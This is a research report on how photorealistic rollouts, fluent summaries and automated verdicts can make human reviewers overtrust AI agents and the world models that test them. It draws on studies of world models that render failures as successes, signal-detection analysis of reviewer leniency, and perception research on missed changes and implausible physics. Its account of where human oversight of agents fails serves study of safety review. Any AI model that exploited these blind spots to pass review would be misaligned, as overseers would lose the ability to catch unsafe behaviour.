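# How realism and polish in training environments bias human judgment of agent safety

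## What a reviewer sees and what a sign-off claims

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, such as a controller that steers a robot or a language model that operates software tools. Developers usually train and test an agent in a training environment before they give it real work. The environment may be a physics simulator, a mock office with invented emails, or a world model. A world model is a learned model that predicts what the agent would observe after each action, often as generated video. Someone then reviews the results and decides whether the agent is fit for use.

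That reviewer works mostly from pictures and prose. Some features of this material, such as photographic lighting on a simulated floor or a tidy write-up of a test run, make it look real or read well but don't in themselves make it more accurate. This report calls those features polish. Polish may produce overtrust, which is more confidence in an agent or its environment than their measured reliability supports. It is hard to tell whether it does, partly because people mean several different things by a "realistic" test, and partly because hardly anyone has measured the effect on the decision to sign off.

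### From rollout to signature

Suppose a company wants a wheeled robot to carry boxes through a warehouse where people also work. The robot's policy, the trained network that chooses each movement, works from camera images. The company cannot stage thousands of near-collisions with its staff, so it trains a world model on footage from the warehouse and runs the policy inside it. Each run produces a rollout, a recording of what the policy observed and did. The company collects 2,000 rollouts, and in some of them a worker steps out from behind a shelf.

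The reviewer gets a few dozen clips from the 2,000 videos, a table of success rates, and perhaps a written summary and a pass or fail that another model has assigned to each run. Lifelike clips encourage naive realism, the assumption that a realistic picture is an informative one. A fluent summary is easy to read, and people can mistake that ease (psychologists call it processing fluency) for a sign of truth. Ready-made verdicts encourage automation bias, over-reliance on automated output. The reviewer watches the robot brake for the worker, finds nothing alarming in the table, and records the sign-off, a signed statement that the robot is fit to run in shared aisles up to a certain speed.

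Reviewers of software agents read transcripts instead of watching videos, and the load is no lighter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes overseers who face long, fast streams of reasoning, tool calls and plans, and who stop paying close attention after approving too many prompts. It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. It is a position paper, and it concerns people who supervise agents at work more than people who certify them beforehand, but both groups review much the same material.

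A reviewer who signs off is making a claim about how the robot will behave in a real warehouse next month, based on clips of a generated one. The claim holds only if the clips fairly represent the 2,000 runs, the reviewer reads them correctly, and the generated warehouse reacted to the robot as the real one would. Watching more carefully helps only with reading the clips correctly.

### Trusting the robot and trusting the warehouse

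The reviewer therefore trusts both the agent and the environment that tested it. Engineers have long used simulators that they built by hand and checked against physics, so the policy was the only unproven part. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) point out that a generative world model is itself learned and unverified, so it needs testing as well as the policy. They call this change a "trust inversion".

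They also explain where such a model is likely to go wrong. It learns from logs of actions typically chosen by a competent human driver, and those logs support its predictions only for the kinds of action they contain. A policy under test may act quite differently. In the warehouse, footage of careful forklift drivers contains few late stops, so the world model has little data on what happens after a late stop, which is what the reviewer needs to know.

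Suppose the robot handles a difficult crossing safely 70% of the time, but the environment makes four in five of its failures look like successes on screen. The reviewer sees a success rate of 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.30, or 94%. Ten times as many rollouts would narrow the margin of error around 94% without bringing the estimate closer to 70%.

Errors of this kind occur in released systems. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful robot demonstrations, altered the actions (a weak grip, an early release), ran the altered versions to see which failed, and then checked what world models predicted for them. On 484 verified failures from one suite of simulated tasks, a released model gave 79% a score on the success side of the midpoint. It also ranked successes against failures no better than chance, with a 0.497 probability of scoring a random success above a random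 failure. On a physical arm, a model they fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations predicted outcomes closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure for 27 of 30 failing action sequences.

A human reviewer can correctly judge that a generated video shows success and still be wrong about the robot, because the video may not show the robot's failure. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared people's labels of generated videos of two-armed robot tasks with the outcomes in a reference simulator. For the baseline predictions, the line of best fit was y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate and y is the rate that people saw. On that line, a policy that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time, while one that succeeded 90% of the time would appear to succeed 91% of the time. The videos mainly overstated the success of bad policies, because they showed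 completed tasks where the grasp had in fact failed.

### Looking right, reacting right, predicting right

"Realistic" can refer to three properties of an environment. Visual fidelity is how closely it looks like the real setting. Behavioural fidelity is how closely its responses to an agent's actions match those of the real setting. Predictive validity is how well results in the environment predict results in the real setting. An environment can have any one of these properties without the others.

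Oefinger and colleagues compared two driving world models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with slightly more realistic video followed commands less often. They measured realism with Fréchet Video Distance, a statistical measure of how far generated video departs from real footage (lower is better). Vista scored 151.3 and Epona 159.4. They then commanded particular manoeuvres and used a separate recognition model to infer which manoeuvre each video showed. The manoeuvre matched the command in 33% of Vista's rollouts and 54% of Epona's, where chance is 12.5%. This shows that realism and response to commands can diverge, but a single pair of models cannot show how often they do. If a model like Vista simulated a warehouse, the video would look fine, but the robot would often do something other than what its policy commanded, so a success rate from those runs would be weak evidence of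 how the policy would perform in a real warehouse.

A simulator with only behavioural fidelity might have a robot that moves exactly as the real one does under the same commands, in a world of flat grey surfaces. A policy that learned from real camera images might fail there simply because it did not recognise a box, so its score would predict little about its performance in the real world. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) treats movement and appearance as two separate gaps. Li and colleagues tuned the simulated controller until its movements tracked recorded real ones, and separately added real backgrounds and textures to the images. When a policy works from a camera, visual fidelity is therefore part of the test, even if it also impresses reviewers. Li and colleagues wanted an environment "realistic enough" for its results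 to carry over, which is a different goal from impressing an onlooker.

Results can also carry over from a crude environment. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained a navigation policy on depth images alone, in a simulator that skipped the physics of walking and "teleported" a four-legged robot to each next position. On a real robot in an office lobby, the policy succeeded in all five test episodes and took paths similar to its simulated ones. Their policies trained with fuller physics succeeded in 20–60% of episodes and took paths that did not correspond to the simulated ones. The less detailed simulator therefore had the smaller sim-to-real gap, the difference between an agent's behaviour in simulation and in reality. However, five episodes is very few, and the simulator must have got the robot's overall path roughly right even though it ignored the legs.

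Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation. For world models, *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines it as the correlation, across a set of policies, between success rates in the real world and in the model. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a very high correlation, 0.983, for six robot policies, each on 90 matched sessions. In that study, the world model received each policy's sequence of actions, so no policy had to react to generated images.

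A correlation is also more useful to a developer than to a safety reviewer, whose sign-off concerns one robot's absolute level of risk. Adding 15 points to every policy's success rate would not change the correlation, because it measures whether better policies score higher, not whether the scores are right. Li and colleagues said openly that they wanted a signal for choosing between policies during development and were not proposing to replace real tests.

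A world model can predict success rates moderately well and still predict almost nothing about how policies fail. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same policies in seven world models and a reference simulator. In the best model, success rates correlated with the reference at 0.597, but the correlation for the stage of the task at which each policy failed was 0.052. Repeat runs of the reference simulator scored 0.942 and 0.903 on these measures, so chance variation does not explain the gap. The models also understated how much changes to the scene affected success. When a bottle's starting angle changed from −60° to −80°, one policy's success in the reference fell from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 points. Across all such comparisons on that platform, 95.2% understated the effect of the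 change. A world model could therefore give the warehouse reviewer a roughly correct count of the boxes that arrive, but no indication of the shelf spacing at which the robot stops detecting people.

### Leniency and discrimination

Errors in the environment corrupt the evidence, while polish may change how a reviewer responds to the same evidence. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, separates these two effects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes it as a framework for human oversight of AI.

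The model treats a reviewer as someone who forms an impression of how dangerous each agent is and rejects those above some threshold. Unsafe agents give stronger impressions of danger on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold produces mistakes. Let H be the share of unsafe agents that the reviewer rejects and F the share of safe agents that the reviewer rejects. Let z be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a proportion into a distance from the mean in standard deviations. Then, in the equal-variance form that *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also uses:

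d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is how far apart safe and unsafe agents appear to the reviewer. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of danger the reviewer needs before rejecting an agent. Zero is neutral, and a positive value means the reviewer is lenient. Bias here means the rise in c that polish causes when the agents and their recorded behaviour stay the same.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Reviewers judge the same rollouts, once with plain rendering and once with polished rendering.

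| Rendering | H | F | d′ | c | Unsafe agents approved, per 100 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 20 |
| Polished | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 40 |

The reviewers can tell safe agents from unsafe ones almost as well as before, yet they approve twice as many unsafe agents. Accuracy scores can hide this completely. If 100 of every 1,000 candidate agents are unsafe, reviewers make 800 correct decisions in the plain condition and 870 in the polished one. The polished condition makes them more lenient, so they wrongly reject 90 fewer safe agents but approve 20 more unsafe ones. An organisation that graded its reviewers on accuracy would conclude that the better graphics had helped.

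With these numbers, the polished condition is worse only if approving an unsafe agent is more than four and a half times as bad as rejecting a safe one. That is surely true for a robot that can run into people, but it may not be for one that sorts socks. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that over-reliance means using a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and that a test that scores only the errors caught rewards reviewers for being suspicious of everything.

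An environment can also be strict without being good at telling success from failure. On one task suite used by Xu and colleagues, the released world model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also scored 99.7% of successes as failures. When an environment makes safe and unsafe behaviour hard to tell apart in this way, d′ falls for anyone who relies on it, and changing the threshold won't restore it.

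### The state of the direct evidence

Measuring the bias properly would require agents whose real-world safety has already been established, plain and polished versions of the same rollouts, and reviewers who make actual approval decisions. No published experiment appears to have done this. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, and it is mixed.

*Context-Based Interface Prototyping* (Hoggenmueller, Tran and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing how visual realism affects a reviewer's judgment. It showed 42 people the same automated vehicle behaving in the same way in filmed virtual reality, computer-generated virtual reality and flat video, with 14 people seeing each version first. Participants found the filmed version more natural. Their trust in the vehicle averaged 4.98 out of 7 for filmed virtual reality, 4.64 for computer-generated virtual reality and 4.37 for flat video,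 differences that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). However, a comparison between groups of 14 could easily miss a moderate effect. In interviews after everyone had seen all three versions, 15 people said they trusted the vehicle more in the real footage, while 11 reported no change. The participants were members of the public rating their own trust as pedestrians, and they did not have to sign off on the vehicle's safety.

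AI advice can shift people's decision threshold without clearly changing their ability to discriminate. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme. Compared with people working unaided, those who received an AI recommendation had a criterion 0.19 lower, and those who also received an explanation and uncertainty cues had one 0.34 lower. A lower criterion here means that people were more willing to say the theme was present. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Task knowledge improved sensitivity but did not affect the criterion, so expertise may not protect reviewers from this shift. However, the experiment varied advice rather than polish, and its word task was very different from reviewing an agent in a warehouse.

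Only one study here varies polish and records a decision to accept or reject, and its reviewers were language models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to audit restaurant recommendations and changed only how elaborate the attached account of "checking" was. More elaborate accounts made the models stricter. When the evidence did not name the restaurant it described, wrongful rejections rose from 39% to 60%, the response criterion c fell from −0.94 to −1.58, and sensitivity d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68. Two of the five models barely changed. Chen and colleagues did not test human reviewers on these items, and they always left the evidence of an error visible, whereas a world model that hides a failed grasp leaves no such evidence.

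## Why realistic images raise confidence

The term "naive realism" comes from a series of studies for the US Navy in which users preferred displays that looked like real scenes and expected to do better with them, but did worse. Smallman and St. John (2005), in *Naive Realism*, attributed this to "misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays". On this account, people overrate both the graphics and their own eyesight. The warehouse reviewer would assume that anything dangerous the robot did in a clip would have been obvious.

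Smallman and St. John trace the mistake to ordinary experience. The brain samples little of a scene and fills in the rest with assumptions, and people rarely notice the resulting errors. Because a full scene appears at once and without effort when they open their eyes, they conclude that seeing is easy, accurate and complete. If that were true, a designer would only have to reproduce a scene faithfully for viewers to take in everything it contained.

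### Three mistaken beliefs about seeing

People consistently identify ships and aircraft better from abstract military symbols than from miniature pictures, which they would not do if seeing were easy. Smallman, St. John and their colleagues found this by comparing the two in naming, memory and visual search tasks, although users preferred the realistic icons and thought they would help. Many real aircraft look alike, so realistic icons of them do too, whereas the military designs its symbols to look different from one another. A realistic icon can also make separate facts, such as heading and descent, hard to tell apart. In one of their examples, two icons appear to point the same way, although one aircraft is flying level to the southeast and the other is descending to the east.

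People see less accurately over distance than they believe. In a perspective view, lengths that run away from the viewer shrink faster with distance than widths do. If a small rectangle painted on a warehouse floor is moved twice as far from the camera, its width on screen halves, but its depth on screen falls to about a quarter. Smallman and St. John found that people assume both shrink at the slower rate. They would therefore expect the depth on screen to halve, see that it had fallen to a quarter, and judge the rectangle to be half as deep as it is. The same misconception appeared in 71% of line drawings by a large sample of psychology students. People judge distances accurately within arm's reach, where their own movements keep correcting them, but they get no such correction from a video.

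In a rollout, this error could make a reviewer too strict. If the robot stops behind a worker along the camera's line of sight, the gap between them will look smaller than it is. Naive realism predicts that people will be too sure of such a judgment, but not that the judgment will favour the agent. The size of the error also depends on where the robot stops, which makes runs harder to compare and would tend to lower d′, the reviewer's ability to tell safe agents from unsafe ones.

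People also believe that they see everything in view. Smallman and St. John cite a well-known demonstration in which an experimenter asked a pedestrian for directions, two men carried a door between them, and a different person took the experimenter's place behind it. Most pedestrians didn't notice. *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reports a naval version of this test. Participants watched 13 or 40 simulated aircraft and reported threatening changes in the aircraft's behaviour. With a standard display, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. Trying the task corrected some of their overconfidence, lowering their confidence in their ability to do it by 26%. Someone who misses a failure in a rollout video usually gets no such correction, because they don't find out that they missed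 it.

### Instant replay against a table of changes

The same researchers built an aid called CHEX, short for Change History EXplicit. It logs each important change in a plain table, with the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map. In the experiment with 13 or 40 aircraft, people shown 40 identified changes 80% faster with CHEX than with the standard display. None of the participants had a replay tool.

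In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) reasoned that instant replay appeals to people because it is familiar and shows events as they happened. In their experience, which they call anecdotal evidence, many users and display design specialists expected it to be useful. Their experiment had 35 participants from the general public, local universities and the researchers' own company. Each participant monitored about 50 aircraft through three 15-minute scenarios, with an average of 36 changes to report per scenario. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

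Each participant had one of five displays. The first group had only the map. The second could also press a button to replay everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed. The third had a replay that also marked each changed aircraft with a red triangle and a sound. The fourth had those markers on the live map, without a replay, and the fifth had CHEX. The table compares the map alone, the basic replay and CHEX.

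| Aid | Changes reported | Seconds to report a change that happened on screen | Seconds to report a change that happened during an interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | 60% | 17 | 23 |
| Basic replay | 60% | 22 | 32 |
| CHEX | 100% | 1 | 10 |

Overall, CHEX users responded 57% faster than people with the map alone and missed no changes. People with basic replay found the same share of changes as those with the map alone, but were slower than every other group once the analysis separated easy changes from hard ones. Adding markers to the replay raised the share found to nearly 80%. People with markers on the live map missed few changes but made the most mistakes about what had changed, because the triangles showed only that something had changed.

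Participants pressed the basic replay button 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the last. St. John and colleagues read this as persistent faith in a tool that wasn't working. That may be right, but each participant had only one tool and couldn't compare it with the others, so they may have kept using replay because they had nothing better.

For someone who reviews rollout videos, the 60% matters more than the slowness of replay, because a reviewer can pause a recording without missing new events. The replay group was seeing the events for the first time, yet it found no more changes than people who saw only the aftermath.

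Suppose the company runs 2,000 rollouts of the difficult crossing from the previous section, where the robot fails 30% of the time and the environment hides four in five failures. Only 120 of the 600 failures would be visible. A reviewer who watched every video and caught 60% of the visible failures would find 72 and estimate the success rate at 96.4%, when the true figure is 70%. A real reviewer would probably catch more, because the 60% comes from a much busier display and a collision is easier to spot than a change of altitude. But even a reviewer who caught every visible failure would estimate 94%, so most of the error comes from the environment.

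CHEX works only in some conditions. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, rebuilt it in a different naval simulation. When spotting changes was the only task, 39 students missed fewer changes with CHEX than without it and found the work less demanding. Another 51 students also had to classify aircraft and fire at hostile ones. Those with CHEX missed 14.9% of critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the CHEX users reported more mental effort and let more hostile aircraft hit the ship. This version of the table listed every change, trivial or critical, so consulting it probably took a lot of effort.

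Vallières and colleagues also tracked participants' eyes. In the busier task, people looked at almost nine in ten of the critical changes, and CHEX users were more likely than the others to look at a change and still miss it. A reviewer can therefore look at a failure without noticing it, especially when the review involves other work. A later section on review procedures discusses whether change tables would help people who review agents.

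### Expertise and map displays

*Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays* (Hegarty, Smallman and Stull, 2012) tested whether students and professionals prefer the weather maps that serve them best. Undergraduates answered questions more slowly and made more errors when the maps showed variables that the question didn't need, yet they favoured complex, realistic-looking maps about a third of the time. Experienced meteorologists were also slower and less accurate with the complex maps, but they were just as likely as students to prefer geographically realistic maps and more likely to want extra weather variables. Their expertise did not make them better at choosing maps, so roboticists may be no better than novices at choosing how to view rollouts. Still, a third is a minority of choices, so this preference for realism, known as naive realism, seems to be common but not universal.

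The evidence on moving images is similar. Hegarty (2011) describes a review by Barbara Tversky and colleagues which found that animations explained how machines and biological processes work no better than still diagrams did. In an animation, several parts move at once and the critical phase is often over quickly, so people cannot attend to it all. Playback controls don't necessarily solve this. In one study that Hegarty cites, students who had them still formed a mental model of a machine that contradicted the animation.

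Experts' preference for a plainer format can also be a poor guide to how well people will perform with it. Hegarty recounts how twentieth-century statisticians came to scorn the pie chart in favour of bars, until careful experiments found pie charts as good as divided bars for some tasks and better for others.

A 2011 review by Smallman and Maia Cook returned to naive realism. Chong (2018), in *Evaluating the Effect of Display Realism on Natural Resource Decision Making*, cites it and Hegarty's work for the finding that people prefer realistic displays and have more confidence in them, even though they take more time and effort. Chong's own experiment gives the theory more modest support. Students ranked sites for a land management project, once on a flat map and once on a three-dimensional map draped with aerial photographs. The 38 students included in the results took an average of 701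 seconds with the flat map and 834 with the realistic one. Their accuracy was 92% with the flat map and 96% with the realistic one, which is not a significant difference.

Most of Chong's participants also judged their speed sensibly. Twenty-nine of the 38 thought they had been faster with the flat map, and seven of the other nine had been faster with it without realizing. Coltekin, Francelet and colleagues (2018) concluded that satellite maps may be more fun than road maps but take more mental effort for many tasks, even for people with strong spatial skills. Chong's participants had no time limit and earned a bonus for correct answers, which probably kept accuracy high on both maps. Realistic graphics might therefore only slow down a reviewer who has plenty of time, but a reviewer with several hundred clips to finish by Friday would be more likely to lose accuracy as well.

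### Lifelike mannequins and self-confidence

The display studies mostly asked people which picture they preferred. In a randomised trial, *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence*, Massoth, Röder and colleagues (2019) had medical students rate themselves. They taught resuscitation to 135 fourth-year students at the University of Münster. Of these, 67 trained in a mock intensive care unit on a mannequin that breathed, spoke, turned blue and had a pulse. The other 68 trained in an ordinary ward room on a simpler mannequin. Both groups had the same course content.

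Both groups' average scores on a 20-question test rose by 4.5 points, from 12 to 16.5 in the lifelike group and from 11.5 to 16 in the plain group. Students then treated a simulated cardiac arrest in teams of four, and two raters scored videos of them on about 25 items. The groups did similarly on most items, but the plain group did significantly better on four. For example, 42% of the plain group kept up chest compressions while preparing the defibrillator, compared with 21% of the lifelike group, and 69% of the plain group assessed the heart rhythm, compared with 51% of the lifelike group. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference among 25 comparisons, so the study is better evidence that the lifelike mannequin didn't help than that it did harm.

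After the course, 41% of the lifelike group believed they could handle a resuscitation better than students in the plain group, whom they had never seen at work. But much of this confidence came before the training. Students knew which mannequin they would use, and 69% of the lifelike group expected to learn more because of it. Afterwards 53% still thought so, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The paper's title attributes the overconfidence to the simulation, but knowing they would use the better equipment seems to have been enough to produce it. If reviewers react the same way, the words "tested in a photorealistic simulator" could raise their confidence before they watch any clips.

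Training on the plain mannequin made people less likely to think the lifelike simulator was better. Before the course, 69% of the plain group believed that more technical features meant more learning and preferred the lifelike simulator. By the end, only 38% of that group still thought it superior, compared with 88% of those who had trained on it. The plain group had found that a simple mannequin could teach them, but the lifelike group had no such experience to test its expectations against. A reviewer who sees only polished rollouts is in much the same position as the lifelike group.

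The trial has weaknesses. The tutors and raters knew which group each student belonged to. The performance scores also describe teams while the self-ratings describe individuals, so nobody can tell whether the particular students who felt superior were wrong.

Other trials have favoured lifelike mannequins. Tufts, Hensley and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing High-fidelity Simulators in Improving Trainee Confidence and Competency in Code Management*, randomised 50 third-year students to learn infant resuscitation on a lifelike or a traditional mannequin. The lifelike group did better on four of 11 required actions. For example, 96% checked the pulse, against 48% of the traditional group, and 78% checked how quickly colour returned to the skin after pressure, against 22%. The lifelike group was also more confident on three of 14 survey questions. Tufts and colleagues cite three further trials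 in which lifelike simulation led to better performance, and two that found no difference.

Their own result is hard to interpret because different staff taught the two groups, then tested their own students on the mannequin used in training. The group with the lifelike mannequin did better on four actions, all of them checks of the airway, breathing or circulation, which such mannequins imitate. The students may have learned to look for these signs, as Tufts and colleagues believe, or they may have had more to look at during the test. Either way, the realism was relevant to the task. Smallman and St. John make a similar allowance for firefighters, who must learn to work in smoke, heat and noise.

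In both trials the students with the lifelike mannequin were more confident, on at least some measures, but they also performed better only in the American trial. Their confidence is therefore weak evidence that the realism taught them anything. Similarly, a reviewer who feels surer of a robot after watching photorealistic footage may have learned something about how the robot behaves around people, or may simply expect a test to be good because it looks good.

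### From displays and trainees to sign-off

None of these participants had to decide whether to approve an AI agent. The evidence on missed changes and misjudged distances probably carries over best, because searching rollouts for failures is much like searching a display for threats, though error rates will differ with the number of moving objects and the time available. The evidence on confidence carries over less securely, because Massoth and colleagues' students were judging their own skill. People who overrate themselves after realistic training may not also overrate a robot after a realistic test.

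Courts are a closer parallel, since judges and jurors use pictures to decide about something they did not witness. In *Visual common sense*, Feigenson argues that naive realism makes people overconfident in their reading of visual evidence and less open to other interpretations. This reduced openness would matter in a safety review, where a colleague may have noticed something in the clip that the reviewer missed. But Feigenson applies existing psychology to the law and reports no experiment testing the argument.

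A reviewer may also have good reasons to want the video. Smallman and St. John acknowledge that some users ask for realism because they fear that a designer will remove information they need. Anyone who relies on a table of changes has to trust whatever compiled it. The CHEX experiments did not address this problem because they tested how best to present changes, not how software should detect them. In a rollout from a world model, the video is often the only record of what happened, so a person or another model has to watch it before anyone can have a table.

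## What reviewers miss when motion looks plausible

When a generated video is the only record of a run, a reviewer who accepts what the robot did also accepts the physics in the clip. A robot that stops half a metre short of a worker may have stopped there only because the world model got the braking wrong. Much of the research on whether people notice such errors comes from computer animation, where the aim is usually to keep viewers from noticing them.

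### Why animators settle for plausible

Games need "believability rather than accuracy", according to *The Art of Deception* (Yeh, Faloutsos and colleagues, 2007), partly because they have little time to compute each frame. A game must show at least 30 frames per second to look continuous, according to Yeh, Faloutsos and Reinman in *Enabling Real-Time Physics Simulation in Future Interactive Entertainment*, so the physics engine gets only part of a thirtieth of a second for each frame. O'Sullivan and Dingliana cite an avalanche simulation that averaged 97 seconds per frame on a workstation of its day, about 2,900 times too long. Programmers therefore sacrifice accuracy where they expect nobody to notice. They may wrap a complicated object in a few spheres and let the spheres collide, or use simpler rules for anything outside the view. *Fool Me Twice* (Yeh, Reinman and colleagues, 2009) treats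 viewers' tolerance of errors as a way to gain speed.

The other reason is taste. DreamWorks' *RBD in Post* (2018) describes a shot for which artists simulated a horse breaking apart, played the result backwards, retimed each piece and added noise to its path. They could then adjust the motion to suit the director's notes, whereas ordinary simulations of such effects can take months to get approved. The director judged the motion by how it looked, which is enough for a film.

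### How wrong a collision can be

O'Sullivan, Dingliana and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating the visual fidelity of physically based animations*, measured how far they could distort a collision before it looked wrong to viewers. In most of their experiments, a moving ball struck a stationary one at an angle. The program calculated the correct outcome, then altered it by bending the balls' paths, changing their speeds, making them pause on contact, or launching the struck ball too early. After each clip, viewers indicated whether the event looked natural or distorted. Each set of experiments had 14 or 15 participants, mostly students and colleagues, who were asked to imagine the balls in outer space, without gravity or friction.

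A staircase procedure set the size of the distortion, increasing it each time the viewer accepted a clip as natural and decreasing it each time the viewer rejected one. The distortion therefore settled around the viewer's threshold, the level they called natural half the time. Each staircase ended after eight reversals, and the average of the last four gave the threshold estimate. Several staircases ran at once in random order, so viewers could not guess how distorted the next clip would be.

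For a pause on contact, the average threshold was 60 milliseconds. O'Sullivan and colleagues then assumed a bell-shaped curve to estimate how viewers would respond to other values. If T is the threshold and x is the size of the distortion, the probability that a viewer finds the motion natural is equivalent to:

p(x) = 2^(−(x/T)²)

On this curve, a pause of 30 milliseconds would look natural 84% of the time and one of 120 milliseconds only 6%. A robot moving at 2 metres per second covers 12 cm in 60 milliseconds. Reviewers might well miss braking delays longer than this, because nothing in the picture shows when the braking should have started.

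Viewers were more tolerant of balls that moved too fast after the impact than of balls that moved too slowly, and of paths that spread too wide than of paths that stayed too close together. If the greater tolerance for excess speed carries over to braking, it should help a safety reviewer, because a simulator that makes a robot brake too well makes it move too slowly, which is the error viewers accepted less readily. Viewers also tolerated much larger errors in the path of the striking ball than in the path of the struck ball. O'Sullivan and colleagues assumed that this was because people watch the struck ball. By the same logic, a reviewer watching the robot may miss something odd about the box it has just knocked over.

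Viewers also accepted much larger gaps between the balls at the moment of supposed impact when the camera angle hid them. Duinkharjav, Kang and colleagues show in *Evaluating Visual Perception of Object Motion in Dynamic Environments* that people can badly misjudge the direction of a football on screen, and that a different camera angle or scene design reduces the error.

The tolerance for wrong angles was almost twice what Kaiser and Proffitt had found in 1987 using flat disks. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggested that three-dimensional objects leave viewers less certain, which would slightly support the idea that realism hides errors. But their balls and screen were also larger, so the comparison cannot show whether the third dimension caused the difference.

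They also showed that an average plausibility score can hide an implausible bounce. In two animations, they nudged bouncing balls towards chosen spots on the floor and scored each bounce for plausibility. The average scores for angle were nearly equal, at 0.89 and 0.88, but the worst bounce scored 0.02 in one animation and 0.35 in the other. Similarly, a world model's average realism score could hide a single impossible swerve that kept the robot from hitting someone.

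These thresholds apply only to simple collisions without friction or gravity. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite work by Proffitt and Gilden showing that people get worse at noticing wrong motion as a system becomes more complex, so reviewers probably miss larger errors in a busy warehouse than in a collision between two grey balls.

### The snooker table

In *Effect of Scenario on Perceptual Sensitivity to Errors in Animation*, Reitsma and O'Sullivan (2009) compared viewers' tolerance of physical errors in abstract and realistic scenes. Viewers tolerated some errors more in a realistic snooker scene than in an abstract one. Their tolerance did not differ between abstract scenes and scenes that were realistic but neutral.

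If realistic rendering alone made people lenient, the neutral scenes should have had some effect too. Something about snooker seems to matter, and familiarity is an obvious candidate. It would be odd for familiarity to make people more lenient, though, since someone who has watched hundreds of shots ought to know what a wrong one looks like.

Viewers' expectations explain the leniency better. Snooker players put spin on the ball, so viewers can attribute a strange angle after a collision to spin. They have no such reason to assume spin when they see a grey ball in outer space. Earlier experiments by O'Sullivan and Dingliana fit this explanation, because the results suggested that random spin can hide a bad collision and sometimes looks more plausible than the correct motion. However, the same researchers found that people notice fewer bad collisions when similar objects are moving nearby,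 so the other balls on a snooker table might also distract viewers. To separate these explanations, someone would have to test a snooker table drawn in flat grey, or a photorealistic one with only two balls.

Reviewers bring expectations to a warehouse scene. They know that floors get dusty and loads shift, and they can use this knowledge to explain away an odd slide. If these expectations make them lenient, showing them the same warehouse in plain grey would not help much, because they would still know it was a warehouse.

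Realism can also make people stricter. *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors* (Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard, 2008) studied errors in characters' mid-air motion and found that viewers were more sensitive to some of them when the character looked more human. Seeing the character prepare to jump may also have helped viewers detect errors, though the study found no evidence that they were noticing a mismatch between the preparation and the jump. People see human bodies move all day and can't easily explain away one that floats. A reviewer watching a warehouse clip may therefore notice something strange in a worker's walk sooner than in the way a robot stops.

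### Spotting bad physics in generated video

The animation experiments used small, controlled distortions, but video generators make errors of every size. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people notice these errors. It used real clips of physical events, some filmed in the third person and others from the viewpoint of someone working in a kitchen. Five video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, made their own versions from the first frame and a caption. Sixteen untrained viewers watched a random mix of clips, half real and half generated, and made over 12,000 judgments of whether a clip was physically realistic. The clips were silent and lasted 4 to 8 seconds, and no viewer saw both the real and the generated version of the same event.

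Zhang and colleagues measured performance with J, the share of real clips that viewers judged realistic minus the share of flawed generated clips they judged realistic. A viewer who cannot tell the difference scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. Because half the clips were real, the share of correct judgments is (1 + J)/2, so guessing gives 50%. The table's ranges for viewers run from the generator whose errors were hardest to spot to the one whose errors were easiest to spot.

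| Judge | Viewpoint | J | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained viewers | Third person | 24.9–37.1% | 62–69% |
| Untrained viewers | First person | 48.4–61.8% | 74–81% |
| Best AI judge | Third person | 19.1% | 60% |
| Best AI judge | First person | 9.8% | 55% |

People can see some bad physics without training, but a reviewer could not safely rely on this ability. If viewers had accepted 90% of the real clips, they would also have accepted 65% of the flawed third-person clips from the most convincing generator and 28% of the flawed first-person clips from the least convincing one.

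These were also the easy cases, because Zhang and colleagues started with 1,500 events and kept only the 1,121 whose generated versions contained clear errors. Subtler errors would presumably get past more people. On the other hand, the viewers were told to accept a clip unless they saw a clear error, and a reviewer who suspects a fault can slow the video down. In a separate part of the study, 90 annotators with science or engineering degrees, who could use slow motion, found at least one error in 83.3% of third-person and 93.5% of first-person generated clips. But they annotated only generated clips, so nobody knows how many errors they would have mistakenly reported in real ones.

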